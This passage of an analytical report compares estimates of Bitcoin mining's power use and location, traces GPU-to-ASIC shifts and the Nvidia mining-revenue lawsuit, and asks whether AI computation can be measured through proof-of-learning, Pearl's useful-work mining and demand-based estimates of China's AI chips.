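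The result was 5,501 megawatts, or 48.2 terawatt-hours a year, with a range of 35.0 to 72.7. Both limits came from the same reasoning that Cambridge uses. ChemistryViews gives 45.8 terawatt-hours for the later, published version.

The documents were good evidence for only one point in time. Manufacturers don't usually publish such details. Cambridge considered basing its index on manufacturers' market shares but found no reliable figures covering several periods. Sales figures also don't show which machines have been scrapped, and Stoll and colleagues assumed that the hardware ran all year.

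Stoll and colleagues' power estimate can still be compared with Coin Metrics' estimate of efficiency, which is based on nonces. Dividing the power figure by the hashrate and removing overheads gives about 100 joules per terahash in November 2018, while Coin Metrics estimated 89.3 for July. Efficiency was improving, so the true disagreement is probably somewhat more than the 12% between those numbers, but it is much smaller than the gaps between other estimates at the time. Stoll and colleagues list one of 3,441 megawatts for June 2018 and another of 12,080 megawatts for July.

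### How far the estimates disagree

The table gives the main results and the evidence used in each to estimate the mix of machines. The hashrate in every case is calculated from the blocks.

| Estimate | Period | Terawatt-hours a year | Evidence for the mix of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll and colleagues | November 2018 | 48.2 | Manufacturers' share-offering documents |
| Cambridge index before revision | 2021 | 104.0 | Assumed: all profitable models equally common |
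| Cambridge index after revision | 2021 | 89.0 | Assumed: newer profitable models more common |
| Cambridge index before revision | May 2023 | 139 | Assumed: all profitable models equally common |
| Helmy and colleagues | May 2023 | 117 | Nonces in the blocks, and data from real machines |
| Cambridge survey | June 2024 | 138 | Voluntary reports from 49 firms |

The best comparison is for May 2023, when Coin Metrics estimated the network's power at 13.4 gigawatts and Cambridge estimated it at 15.9. Three months later, Cambridge lowered its figures for that year by about 7%. The same reduction would bring its May estimate down to about 14.8 gigawatts. Coin Metrics' estimate would then be roughly 10% lower than Cambridge's, which is close agreement for two methods that use such different evidence about the machines.

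This check is only partial, because both methods use the same hashrate (Cambridge takes its data from Coin Metrics) and both begin with manufacturers' specifications, although Cambridge adjusts these with expert advice. If miners commonly run their machines harder than specified, both estimates could be too low. Only measurements of electricity use could show whether they are.

The Cambridge survey comes closer to such a measurement. Between June and September 2024, the centre asked mining firms about their operations. The 49 firms that gave complete answers had a combined hashrate of 268 exahashes per second, about 48% of the network at the end of June. Cambridge estimated that the average machine used 28.2 joules per terahash. At that rate, the whole network, at about 560 exahashes per second, would draw 15.7 gigawatts, or 138 terawatt-hours a year, around 0.54% of the world's electricity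 consumption.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that the efficiency figure closely matches its index. The survey also supports the assumed electricity price, since the median firm paid 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the firms reported these figures themselves. Cambridge checked that the firms existed and queried unusual answers, but it didn't inspect their meters. The other half of the network may also differ, because firms that answer a long university questionnaire could well have newer machines than miners who avoid attention.

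### Where the machines are

A machine's nonces may reveal its model but not its location. Mining machines usually communicate only with their pool's server, so the pool can see where its members connect from, while outsiders can at best locate the server. The pool's name can also mislead. Helmy notes that pools choose what name, if any, to put in a block and could use someone else's. Some pools also mine blocks that another pool has put together. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) found that six producers of these ready-made blocks were behind more than 95% of the total.

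Stoll and colleagues tried three ways of locating miners in 2018 and got three different results. Based on mining pools, 68% of the hashrate was in Asia. They then recorded which internet addresses first sent out new blocks, but their own server was in the United States, and more than 95% of blocks seemed to come from there. To get a usable estimate, they had to assume a US share of 15%, which put Asia at 34%. Finally, they used a search engine for internet-connected devices and found 2,260 Bitmain machines, of which 19% were in the United States, 16% in Venezuela and only 4% in China. Such a search misses well-protected mines, so the results probably reflect careless owners more than the industry as a whole.

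The Cambridge centre asked mining pools where their members were located. Several shared this information, and the centre began publishing the results as a map in May 2020. China was then by far the largest mining country. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin miners control 65% of the crypto network's processing power* cites an estimate by the investment firm CoinShares that China had 65% of the world's hashrate and Sichuan province alone had 54%.

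The Chinese government banned mining in mid-2021, and China's share on the map fell to zero in July and August. It was back at about 22% in September and still about 21% in January 2022, second only to the United States. Miners could not have installed a fifth of the world's hashrate in one month. Many had probably kept mining through the summer and connected through servers abroad, which made their machines seem to be in other countries. If so, the map understated China's share that summer and overstated the shares of some other countries. In October 2021, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance added a disclaimer to the shares of Germany and Ireland, where rerouted connections were a more likely explanation than large mines.

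The pools may have honestly reported what they could see, but miners who faced punishment had good reason to hide their locations. The method probably worked much better before the ban, when a miner in Sichuan had little to lose by connecting openly. The map ends in January 2022, and Cambridge now treats it as a historical record.

The 2024 survey was meant to fill the gap, but it has the opposite weakness because it covers only miners willing to disclose their activity. The United States accounted for 75.4% of reported activity, followed by Canada with 7.1%, Paraguay with 3.4%, Norway with 2.8% and Kazakhstan with 2.6%. Russia had 2.3%, although Cambridge cites evidence that the real figure is much higher. No firm reported mining in China, and other reports disagree about whether a little or a substantial amount continues there.

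The survey limits the possible range for the United States' share of global hashrate. If the surveyed firms had 48% of the world's hashrate and ran about three-quarters of it in the United States, those machines alone made up roughly 36% of the network. The true US share could be anywhere from 36% to 88%, depending on where everyone else was mining. Cambridge mentions another source's estimate of 36%, which could be right only if the survey covered practically every American miner.

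## How did specialised chips split the mining market?

Bitcoin's hashrate gives some indication of the hardware behind it because practically every machine on the network is built to do the same calculation. Other cryptocurrencies use different algorithms, and an ASIC made for one algorithm is useless for the others. Mining has therefore split into separate markets, each with its own machines and hashrate.

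### From processors to ASICs

In 2009 Bitcoin's first miners used CPUs, the general-purpose processors in their own computers. GPU mining became public in October 2010, according to Biryukov and Feher's *Portrait of a Miner in a Landscape*. In 2011 some miners moved on to FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure for a particular task. The first Bitcoin ASICs reached customers in early 2013.

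| Hardware | Date | Hashes per joule (approximate) | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | 100,000 | |
| GPU | late 2010 | 2 million | 20 times |
| FPGA | 2011 | 20 million | 10 times |
| First ASICs | early 2013 | 100 million | 5 times |
| Average machine in use | July 2018 | 11 billion | 110 times |
| Average machine in use | June 2024 | 35 billion | 3 times |

The first four rows describe typical models, and individual models could differ by a factor of two or more. The last two rows convert the joules-per-terahash estimates given earlier.

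The first ASICs were only about five times better than FPGAs because their makers used old, cheap manufacturing processes. Most of the hundredfold gain by 2018 came from catching up with the processes used for phone and computer chips. Once they had caught up, ASICs could improve only about as fast as other chips.

These gains drove the older hardware out completely. Running Bitcoin's network of late November 2026 on GPUs from 2010 would take about 500,000 gigawatts, more than a hundred times the world's average electricity consumption. The hashrate alone therefore shows that the network runs on ASICs, but not which models.

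### Why there is no single hashrate

A Bitcoin hash is made by applying SHA-256, a fixed sequence of additions and bit operations, twice. A Bitcoin ASIC contains many copies of a circuit that does only this calculation, and it cannot be reprogrammed. Litecoin, launched in 2011, uses an algorithm called scrypt, which fills a block of memory with data and then reads it back in an unpredictable order. A Bitcoin ASIC has neither the circuits nor the memory to do this. Its owner can switch only to another coin that uses SHA-256, such as Bitcoin Cash.

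Hashes of different algorithms also take very different amounts of work. Bitmain's S19 Pro computes about 110 trillion Bitcoin hashes per second and draws 3,250 watts. Bitmain's L7, built for Litecoin, computes about 9.5 billion hashes per second and draws 3,425 watts. One Litecoin hash on the L7 therefore uses about 12,000 times as much electricity as one Bitcoin hash on the S19 Pro.

GPUs can mine many coins, but a card's measured speed depends on the coin. Biryukov and Feher collected the speeds of individual miners from two large Ethereum pools and two large Zcash pools. Zcash's algorithm counts "solutions" instead of hashes. A GTX 1050, a cheap Nvidia gaming card, made 14 million hashes per second on Ethereum or 150 solutions per second on Zcash. If a thousand of these cards moved from Ethereum to Zcash, their contribution to a combined total for the two coins would fall from 14 billion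 to 150,000 per second, even though the same cards were still running.

Adding hashrates across networks can also hide a large mining industry. In September 2022, Bitcoin's hashrate was about 230 exahashes per second and Ethereum's was about 900 terahashes per second. Ethereum would have made up four millionths of the total, even though miners on each network were earning roughly $20 million a day in new coins.

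Biryukov and Feher avoided this problem by using GPUs as the common unit. They measured how the same cards performed on Ethereum, Monero and Zcash, and converted everything to Zcash solutions. In October 2017, mining on Zcash and related coins rose but the combined total barely changed, so they concluded that miners had switched from Ethereum for higher profits. The conversion is only approximate, because fast cards outperformed slow ones by much more on Zcash than on Ethereum. It also stops working once ASICs join a network, because a solution no longer represents a fixed amount of GPU time.

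Analysts can compare networks with different hardware only by using measures that don't depend on the mining algorithm. Electricity use is the most physical of these, but to calculate it, analysts must estimate the machines' efficiency separately for each coin. Hardware cost depends on when the owner bought the machines, since old ones such as the S9 lose nearly all their value. Mining revenue is public and easy to compare, and it roughly limits what miners can spend over the long run, but it follows coin prices more closely than computing.

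### Coins that tried to keep ASICs out

Some developers worried that a company that designed an ASIC could mine with it before anyone else and decide who got to buy it (Coin Metrics, 2019). To keep mining open to many people, they chose algorithms that they hoped would favour ordinary hardware, usually by making each guess depend on a large amount of memory. Specialised circuits can speed up arithmetic enormously, but they have less of an advantage when the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

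Designing mining algorithms to resist ASICs usually delayed the chips or reduced their advantage. By 2018 manufacturers were selling ASICs for both Ethereum and Zcash. Biryukov and Feher put the ASICs' efficiency at 2 to 5 times that of GPUs on Ethereum and 10 to 30 times on Zcash. GPUs remained competitive on Ethereum, but on Zcash they soon lost money even with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The number of Zcash miners visible in the pools each day fell from around 60,000 in mid-April 2018 to 13,000 by the end of November.

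Manufacturers had a reason to mine with new chips before announcing them. To find out whether they had done so on Zcash, Biryukov and Feher used a fee built into the popular GPU mining programs. Each program spent about 2% of its time mining for its own developer. The researchers identified the developers' payment addresses, estimated the hashrate behind them and multiplied it by 50 to get the programs' total hashrate. For most of the period before May 2018, these programs accounted for an estimated 60 to 80% of the hashrate of Zcash and related coins.

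Hidden ASICs would not normally have run those programs, so a growing fleet of them should have steadily reduced the share, but the researchers saw no decline. The remainder could have come from GPUs that ran free software or had the fee disabled. The share collapsed when the first public ASICs shipped in June, which is good evidence that the method could detect ASICs. An owner who knew about the test could have defeated it cheaply by sending the developers a fraction of the ASICs' earnings.

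Monero's case was clearer. *Issue #392* (2019) of the Bitcoin newsletter TFTC describes Monero's hashrate rising steeply after block 1,400,000, mined in September 2017. The winning nonces stopped looking random at about the same time. Bitmain and others announced Monero ASICs only in early 2018, so somebody had probably been using such machines for months before then.

In April 2018 Monero's developers changed the algorithm. GPU owners needed only new software, but the ASICs could not run the new version. The hashrate dropped at once and the nonce pattern vanished. (The newsletter dates this to October, when Monero made its second change.)

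The change also offered a way to estimate how much of the hashrate came from ASICs. If a network's hashrate falls from 1,000 to 400 units when the new rules take effect, ASICs must have supplied 60% of the old total, provided that GPUs are equally fast under both sets of rules and all their owners update. Neither condition holds exactly. Some owners update late, while others join because mining is more profitable without the ASICs. Some of Monero's hashrate may also have gone to the several breakaway coins created by the April change.

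Coin Metrics found that a new nonce pattern and another sharp rise in difficulty soon followed the second change, and that a third change stopped the pattern. In November 2019 Monero adopted RandomX, which makes miners run randomly generated programs and so favours CPUs, the hardware that Bitcoin miners had abandoned nine years earlier.

### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum was by far the largest coin mined on GPUs until 15 September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake, a system in which people who deposit coins take turns adding blocks and nobody needs to make guesses. Its hashrate fell from about 900 terahashes per second to zero, although the cards that had been mining it still existed.

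Estimating how many cards that was requires assuming how fast they were. There would have been 64 million if they were all GTX 1050s, or 9 million if they were all RTX 3080s, a much faster model from 2020 that managed around 100 million hashes per second. A plausible average for a mix of old and new cards is 30 to 60 million hashes per second, which gives 15 to 30 million cards. Ethereum ASICs also supplied an unknown part of the hashrate, so the true number of GPUs was somewhat lower.

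Few of them went on to mine other coins. The closest substitute was Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin with a nearly identical algorithm. Its hashrate jumped from around 50 terahashes per second to around 300 as Ethereum mining ended, but fell to about 150 within two months. The remaining gain was roughly a tenth of the hashrate Ethereum had lost, and some of it came from ASICs. Other coins mined with GPUs gained a little too. Ethereum Classic was issuing only about $600,000 of new coins a day, compared with roughly $20 million for Ethereum, so most miners would have lost money by switching.

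Nobody counted where the cards went. Many were sold second-hand to gamers, and others stayed in storage or in their racks. A few mining firms started renting out computing power. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner but built its AI business mainly on data-centre chips it bought later.

Most mining cards were poor substitutes for those because they had too little memory and slow connections between cards. From January 2018, Nvidia's software licence also barred data centres from using GeForce cards, the company's gaming line, for anything except "blockchain processing".

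### Counting Nvidia's chips from the hashrate

In the mining boom of 2017 and 2018, investors wanted to know how many of Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards were going to miners. Nvidia mostly sold its chips to equipment manufacturers, so its sales figures did not identify the final users. In May 2017 it introduced a separate card for miners and reported revenue from that card outside its gaming business, but it counted every GeForce sale as gaming revenue, whoever bought the card.

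In August 2017 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the mining card served "the large majority" of miners' demand and that small miners were still buying GeForce cards "here and there". The full remark appears in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026), where the judge rebuked the shareholders suing Nvidia for repeatedly misquoting it. Mining collapsed in 2018, and that November Nvidia's shares fell 28.5% in two trading days after the company lowered its forecast.

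The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was the first to settle with Nvidia. The SEC (2022) found that in two consecutive quarters the company did not disclose that mining was a significant element of the growth of its gaming business. NYU's *Defendant Name*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, quotes the SEC's finding that Nvidia had information indicating this at the time. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings (Goodwin, *SEC Enforcement Broadens Its Crypto Focus*, 2022).

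The shareholders needed an amount. They hired Prysm Group, an economic consultancy, which calculated one from the hashrate. *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (Fletcher and Sanchez, 2023), an appeals court ruling, sets out the steps:

1. Prysm took the three most popular GPU-mined coins and measured how much each one's peak hashrate had risen from one quarter to the next.
2. It divided the increase by the speed of a GTX 1060, which it treated as the standard card. The answer was about 16.9 million GPUs.
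3. It assumed that Nvidia had made 69% of them, or about 11.7 million.
4. It multiplied that number by the card's list price, less 33% for retailers' markup, and got $1.728 billion.
5. It subtracted the $602 million that Nvidia had reported from its mining card. That left $1.126 billion, which Nvidia would have counted as gaming revenue.

RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank with no connection to the shareholders, had published a similar estimate in January 2019.

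| Estimate | Period | Nvidia's revenue from miners | Amount above the reported $602 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prysm | May 2017 to July 2018 | $1.728 billion | $1.126 billion |
| RBC | February 2017 to July 2018 | $1.95 billion | $1.35 billion |

The court noted that scaling RBC's $1.35 billion down from 18 months to 15 gives $1.125 billion, almost exactly Prysm's figure. The match is partly luck, because the scaling assumes that miners bought evenly throughout the period, but the three months it is meant to remove came before most of the boom. The two analyses also used different market shares for Nvidia, which RBC put at 75%.

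In *Brief for Petitioners* (Dwyer, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's lawyers argued that Prysm wrongly attributed all additional hashrate to GPUs sold in the same quarter, when miners could also have used older cards, gaming cards they already owned or other technology. Cards also take weeks or months to travel from Nvidia to their final buyers. That delay matters for judging what Huang should have known in a particular quarter, but much of its effect averages out over 15 months.

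The "other technology" could well have been ASICs. Undisclosed ASICs were probably mining Monero during the boom, and Zcash ASICs began shipping in June 2018, before Prysm's period ended. If either coin was among Prysm's three, the calculation could have counted ASICs as millions of GPUs that nobody bought.

Nvidia's lawyers also objected that Prysm applied one market share to every coin for the whole period. The pool data supports this objection. Some miners name their machines after the card inside, and Biryukov and Feher counted these names. Only 43% of about 34,000 names on Ethereum referred to Nvidia cards, while all the common cards they list for Zcash were Nvidia's. The sample is imperfect, because only about a tenth of miners used descriptive names and one name may stand for several cards. But even with a 43% share for every coin, Prysm's method would put Nvidia's revenue from miners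 at about $1.08 billion, some $475 million more than Nvidia reported from its mining card.

Some of Prysm's choices made its revenue estimate too low. It left out smaller coins and replacements for broken cards, and it assumed a larger retail markup than usual. Basing the estimate on the GTX 1060 also lowered the revenue, because that card was a cheap way to buy hashrate. But it could make the card count too high. On Zcash, a GTX 1080 Ti was 2.6 times as fast, so miners who bought that model needed far fewer cards. The court's figure of 16.9 million cards is therefore a minimum, as the court described it, only if miners' average card was no faster than a GTX 1060.

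Nvidia's internal data would be the best check on the estimate. Gupta Wessler (2024), the law firm representing the shareholders, describes an internal study that found miners in China bought 1.5 million GeForce cards in roughly the first eight months of 2017, worth at least $225 million. That is at least $150 per card, close to the $148 implied by Prysm's totals. The total is also plausible given Prysm's worldwide estimate of $199 million for May to July alone, since China bought up to half of all GeForce cards.

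Another of the shareholders' claims fits Prysm's figure much less well. A former employee reportedly said that usage data showed more than 60% of GeForce sales going to miners. Nvidia's gaming revenue over the five quarters Prysm studied was about $8 billion, so Prysm's $1.126 billion would be 14% of it. Either Prysm missed most of the sales to miners or the 60% figure is wrong for the period as a whole. The employee later denied making some of the statements attributed to him, and the appeals court did not rely on them.

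Nvidia's lawyers have also used the internal study against the shareholders, pointing out that it found the mining card had captured 73% of estimated mining demand in China within three months of its launch. Huang's description would have been accurate if the same had happened in the rest of the world. Yet in Biryukov and Feher's Ethereum sample, 5,800 machine names referred to the GTX 1060 and only 1,543 to the P106, Nvidia's mining version of that card. Miners had been able to buy the GTX 1060 for about a year longer, so the comparison favours it, but there is little sign that the mining card had replaced gaming cards.

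The courts never had to decide which figure was right. In 2023 two of the three appeal judges let the case against Nvidia and Huang continue. They found Prysm's analysis detailed enough when combined with RBC's report, former employees' accounts and the fall in Nvidia's sales. Judges at that stage assess whether a complaint is adequate and do not test its evidence. The third judge, Gabriel Sanchez, objected that an outside expert's later estimate could not show what Nvidia's own records had contained. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal, then dismissed it in December 2024 without ruling on the dispute.

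In March 2026 the district court allowed the shareholders to sue as a group. On 25 November Nvidia agreed to pay $290 million, according to The News International's *Nvidia agrees to pay $290 million to settle 2018 crypto investor lawsuit* (2026). *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales* (Borja, 2026) reports that the company did not admit wrongdoing. Nvidia agreed to settle before Prysm's estimate could be compared with the company's sales records at trial.

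## Does AI work leave any public trace like a block?

Prysm could estimate how many graphics cards miners had bought only because the cards were mining. If the same cards had been training AI models, no public ledger would have recorded the work. Analysts can measure Bitcoin's hashrate because miners publish their results, must publish them to get paid, can't easily fake them, and all do the same kind of work. AI work fails most of these conditions, though training and inference fail them in different ways.

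### Why training and inference leave no record

A developer can keep a trained model private and charge people to use it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Meta and DeepSeek have let anyone download some of their models, but that was a business decision they can reverse at any time.

Even a released model is poor evidence of how much computation went into it. A developer can start from another developer's model, or train on the answers of a stronger one, and get a capable model with a small fraction of the usual computation. A wasteful developer can use ten times as much computation as a careful one and produce a worse model. A valid block, by contrast, takes a known number of guesses on average, whoever finds it.

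An inference provider has to deliver a result to get paid, but only to the customer, and the record stays in the provider's billing system. Even someone who could read every answer would struggle to work out the computation behind each one, because a provider can use a smaller model or send a stored answer without saying so.

AI work also has no natural unit. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A token from a model with 400 billion parameters takes about fifty times as much arithmetic as one from a model with 8 billion. Ranking posts on Instagram may produce no tokens. Analysts could still add all this up in arithmetic operations, so the lack of published results to count is the bigger problem.

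### Working backwards from released models

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate the computation used to train it. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, the usual formula is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Of the six operations per parameter per token, two produce the model's prediction and four then work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. To do that many, 16,000 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need about ten weeks.

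Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using the full parameter count would overestimate this by a factor of 18.

DeepSeek also disclosed that the training run took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. The two disclosures imply that each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its peak speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter about China and technology, adds 50% to the reported hours. It argues that Chinese developers have strong reasons to understate their computing, both to look efficient and because of export controls. The disclosed figures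 don't rule this out, because with 50% more hours the chips would have averaged 22% of peak speed, which is poor but possible.

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but usually has to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither number for their leading models. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model generates much of its own training text by attempting tasks.

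Unreleased models and experiments leave a larger gap. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations use about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year for training, including failed runs and some 50 million hours of research that never becomes a product. DeepSeek V3's disclosed run would be about 1% of that. The total is largely guesswork, but a list of released models would miss much of the work.

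### Counting tokens

Companies sometimes announce how many tokens they process. Google said in October 2025 that its services were handling 1.3 quadrillion a month. Converting such a figure into a number of chips requires knowing how many tokens a chip processes per hour, which depends on the model, the length of the text and how well the provider groups requests.

ChinaTalk makes this conversion for OpenAI's business customers. It uses figures from an OpenAI report, in which about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to about 290 trillion tokens, which would keep about 41,000 H100-equivalents busy all year at 0.8 million tokens per H100-equivalent hour. The customers probably used more than the minimums, but the chip count also depends on the assumed speed.

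The same ChinaTalk article also says that 300 million casual Chinese users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only around 1,000 H100-equivalents. Each H100-equivalent would have to process 12.5 million tokens an hour, about 16 times the rate assumed for businesses. Casual questions may well go to smaller models, but the choice of rate greatly changes any estimate. Google's announced volume would occupy about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at the slower rate and 140,000 at the faster one.

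### Estimating China's chips from demand

ChinaTalk's main purpose was to estimate how many AI chips China has by working out how many it needs. The calculation has five steps.

1. Add up inference. ChinaTalk estimates that all of China's AI services would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. This includes 50,000 for businesses, 30,000 for recommendation systems, and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, which is the number ChinaTalk trusts least.
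2. Allow for idle time. Traffic falls at night, and providers keep spare capacity for busy periods. If inference chips are in use 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them.
3. Add training. Chips that train for four months a year, and are in use for 80% of that time, each provide 2,336 hours. Dividing 298 million hours by 2,336 gives 128,000 chips.
4. Add the two groups together, which gives about 558,000. ChinaTalk treats this as the minimum China could have.
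5. Allow for chips that are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or held in reserve. ChinaTalk assumes that 20% of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives 2.8 million.

A colleague who had separately counted China's chip supply got 2.7 million, and the two did not compare numbers until both had finished. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimate depends heavily on the last assumption, which ChinaTalk bases on conversations and commonly quoted figures. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, and changing only that assumption from 10% to 30% lowers the estimate from 5.6 million to 1.9 million.

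The last step also appears to count idle time twice. The 20% refers to chips that are working, but the 558,000 includes many idle chips. On average, 237,000 of them are running inference and about 34,000 are training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing the total, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published estimate.

| Share of all chips in use | ChinaTalk's estimate | Without counting idle time twice |
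|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The calculation would be consistent if the 20% were the share of chips in service. But that would leave four-fifths of China's chips idle, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply that 60 to 80% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were already operating. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that it may have missed whole categories of demand, and including them would raise the estimate. Demand estimates can show whether a supply estimate is roughly plausible, but they aren't yet precise enough to distinguish 1.4 million chips from 2.8 million.

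### Proof-of-learning

Since AI work leaves no dependable trace of its own, researchers have tried to create one. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that developers training a model keep a log of the training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the result with the logged copy. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier accepts a close match.

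The log was meant to let developers prove that they had trained a model rather than stolen it. The original argument was that faking a log would take as much computation as training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon challenged this with an attack that exploits the verifier's tolerance. A cheat starts with the finished model, invents a series of earlier copies, and alters the training data until each copy seems to lead to the next.

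*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that existing attacks on proof-of-learning were hard to reproduce or worked only against weakened versions of the scheme, so a verifier could stop them by changing its settings. It then introduced attacks that still work after such changes and need a fraction of the computation. It concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works.

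*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims only to make cheating unprofitable. That could suit a market where people sell training to each other, but a government hiding a military project might be willing to pay extra to cheat.

Even a perfect log would have limited use for monitoring. It would not be public, because verifiers need the training data and the saved copies, which companies guard closely. It would also prove only that a developer did at least a certain amount of training, while enforcing a limit requires proof that the developer did no more.

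### Mining with AI arithmetic

Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, apply Bitcoin's system of rewards to AI. Most of the arithmetic in AI consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. In their scheme, a miner who multiplies two matrices for any purpose also gets a chance of winning a block:

1. The miner hashes its two matrices, A and B, together with a fresh number from the network. The result determines two grids of random noise, E and F, which nobody could have prepared in advance.
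2. The miner multiplies A + E by B + F in small square tiles.
3. It hashes the intermediate results. A hash below the target wins the block.
4. It subtracts the effect of the noise, which leaves the product of A and B that it wanted in the first place.

The noise must take little computation to remove but be impossible to bypass. Each noise matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it looks random within any single tile but has a simple overall structure. When the main matrices are 8,192 numbers wide and the thin ones are 64 wide, creating and removing the noise takes seven thin multiplications, each needing 1/128 of the arithmetic of the main multiplication. This adds about 5.5% to the arithmetic, and the percentage shrinks as the matrices grow.

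If miners hashed only the final answer, cheats could also exploit the simple structure by setting A and B to zero and quickly multiplying the noise alone. Hashing the intermediate results is meant to force them to do the whole calculation, so that multiplying zeros takes as long as multiplying anything else. The security depends on the unproved assumption that no shortcut exists.

In *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, a later version of the paper, Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) measured the overhead on five matrix multiplications taken from two language models. Their method took 8 to 34% longer than Nvidia's standard software. It ranged from 32% faster to 22% slower than vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The slowdown for a whole model should be smaller, since matrix multiplication typically makes up 50 to 80% of the work.

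### Pearl

A network called Pearl has run the scheme since 27 April 2026. Weinstein leads the company behind it, according to *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026). In May, Together AI, which sells access to AI models, announced a language model that mines Pearl while answering customers and is offered at a discount of over 25%. Together AI's page for the model, *Gemma-4-31B-it-Pearl*, lists it as unavailable through its serverless service.

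Pearl's blocks arrive at random in the same way as Bitcoin's, and Kryptex's *PRL mining pool* describes calculating the hashrate from difficulty and block times. On 3 June Kryptex (2026) listed a difficulty of 858 billion and a block about every 136 seconds. Bitcoin's formula turns those into 27.1 exahashes per second, within 2% of the 26.7 that Kryptex gave. (As with other coins, this total can't be compared with Bitcoin's.)

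For the first time, a public ledger gives a running estimate of matrix multiplication on GPUs. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) puts the Pearl network at 24 exahashes per second, equivalent to about 320,000 GPUs drawing 112 megawatts. Those are modest GPUs. An H100 computes 500 to 700 trillion Pearl hashes per second, so 34,000 to 48,000 H100s could produce the same total. That is less than 0.25% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

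Little of this work seems to be useful AI. The network checks that a miner multiplied the matrices correctly, but not where the matrices came from. Basu wrote a program that multiplies random numbers, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. Basu also searched the most widely used mining software and found no sign of code for running AI models. While mining, the software used about 3 gigabytes of memory, far less than a large language model needs. Adding real inference would cut a miner's hashrate by an estimated 10 to 30%, so miners without a paying customer have a reason to leave it out.

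Basu's conclusion that the network produced no useful AI computation goes further than the evidence. The hardware survey covered one pool with about 21% of the hashrate, where fewer than 4% of the machines appeared to be H100s or newer data-centre chips. The official pool accepts only H100s and H200s, so paid inference is more likely to happen there. Philpot's judgement that most of the work is inference nobody bought seems safer. 方 (2026) reports in *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* that this was still the case in late September.

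The original scheme handles only whole-number arithmetic, while most AI training uses floating-point numbers, which can have fractional parts. Pearl published a version for 8-bit floating-point numbers on 14 September, so the scheme may suit more kinds of AI work in future. Even then, Pearl's hashrate would include only computation by operators who chose to join.

At June's price, the network paid out about $1.28 million in new coins a day. Split evenly among 20 million H100-equivalents, each would earn about six cents a day. Renting an H100 cost at least $36 a day, so even a 1% slowdown would cost an operator at least 36 cents, more than the coins were worth. More companies could take part if the coin price were much higher, but a developer that wanted to hide its work could run the same multiplications without the noise, and the work would not show up in Pearl's blocks.

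## How can different AI chips be added into one total?

The computing power of different AI chips can be added together, unlike the hashrates of Bitcoin and Litecoin. Like mining chips, AI chips are specialised, but nearly all of them are built around matrix multiplication, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, a survey of the main designs. With some effort, a developer can run the same model on most of them. A Google chip's computing power can therefore be expressed as a number of H100s, although the number depends on the job.

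### From specification sheet to H100-equivalent

An H100 has a peak "dense" rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high, but it applies only to matrices in which half the numbers are zeros in a set pattern. Amazon's Trainium2 has a dense rate of 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 of an H100 (1,299 ÷ 1,979).

The other conversion rates below follow from the sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

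| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 296 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Google TPUv7 | 4,614 | 2.33 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 2.54 |

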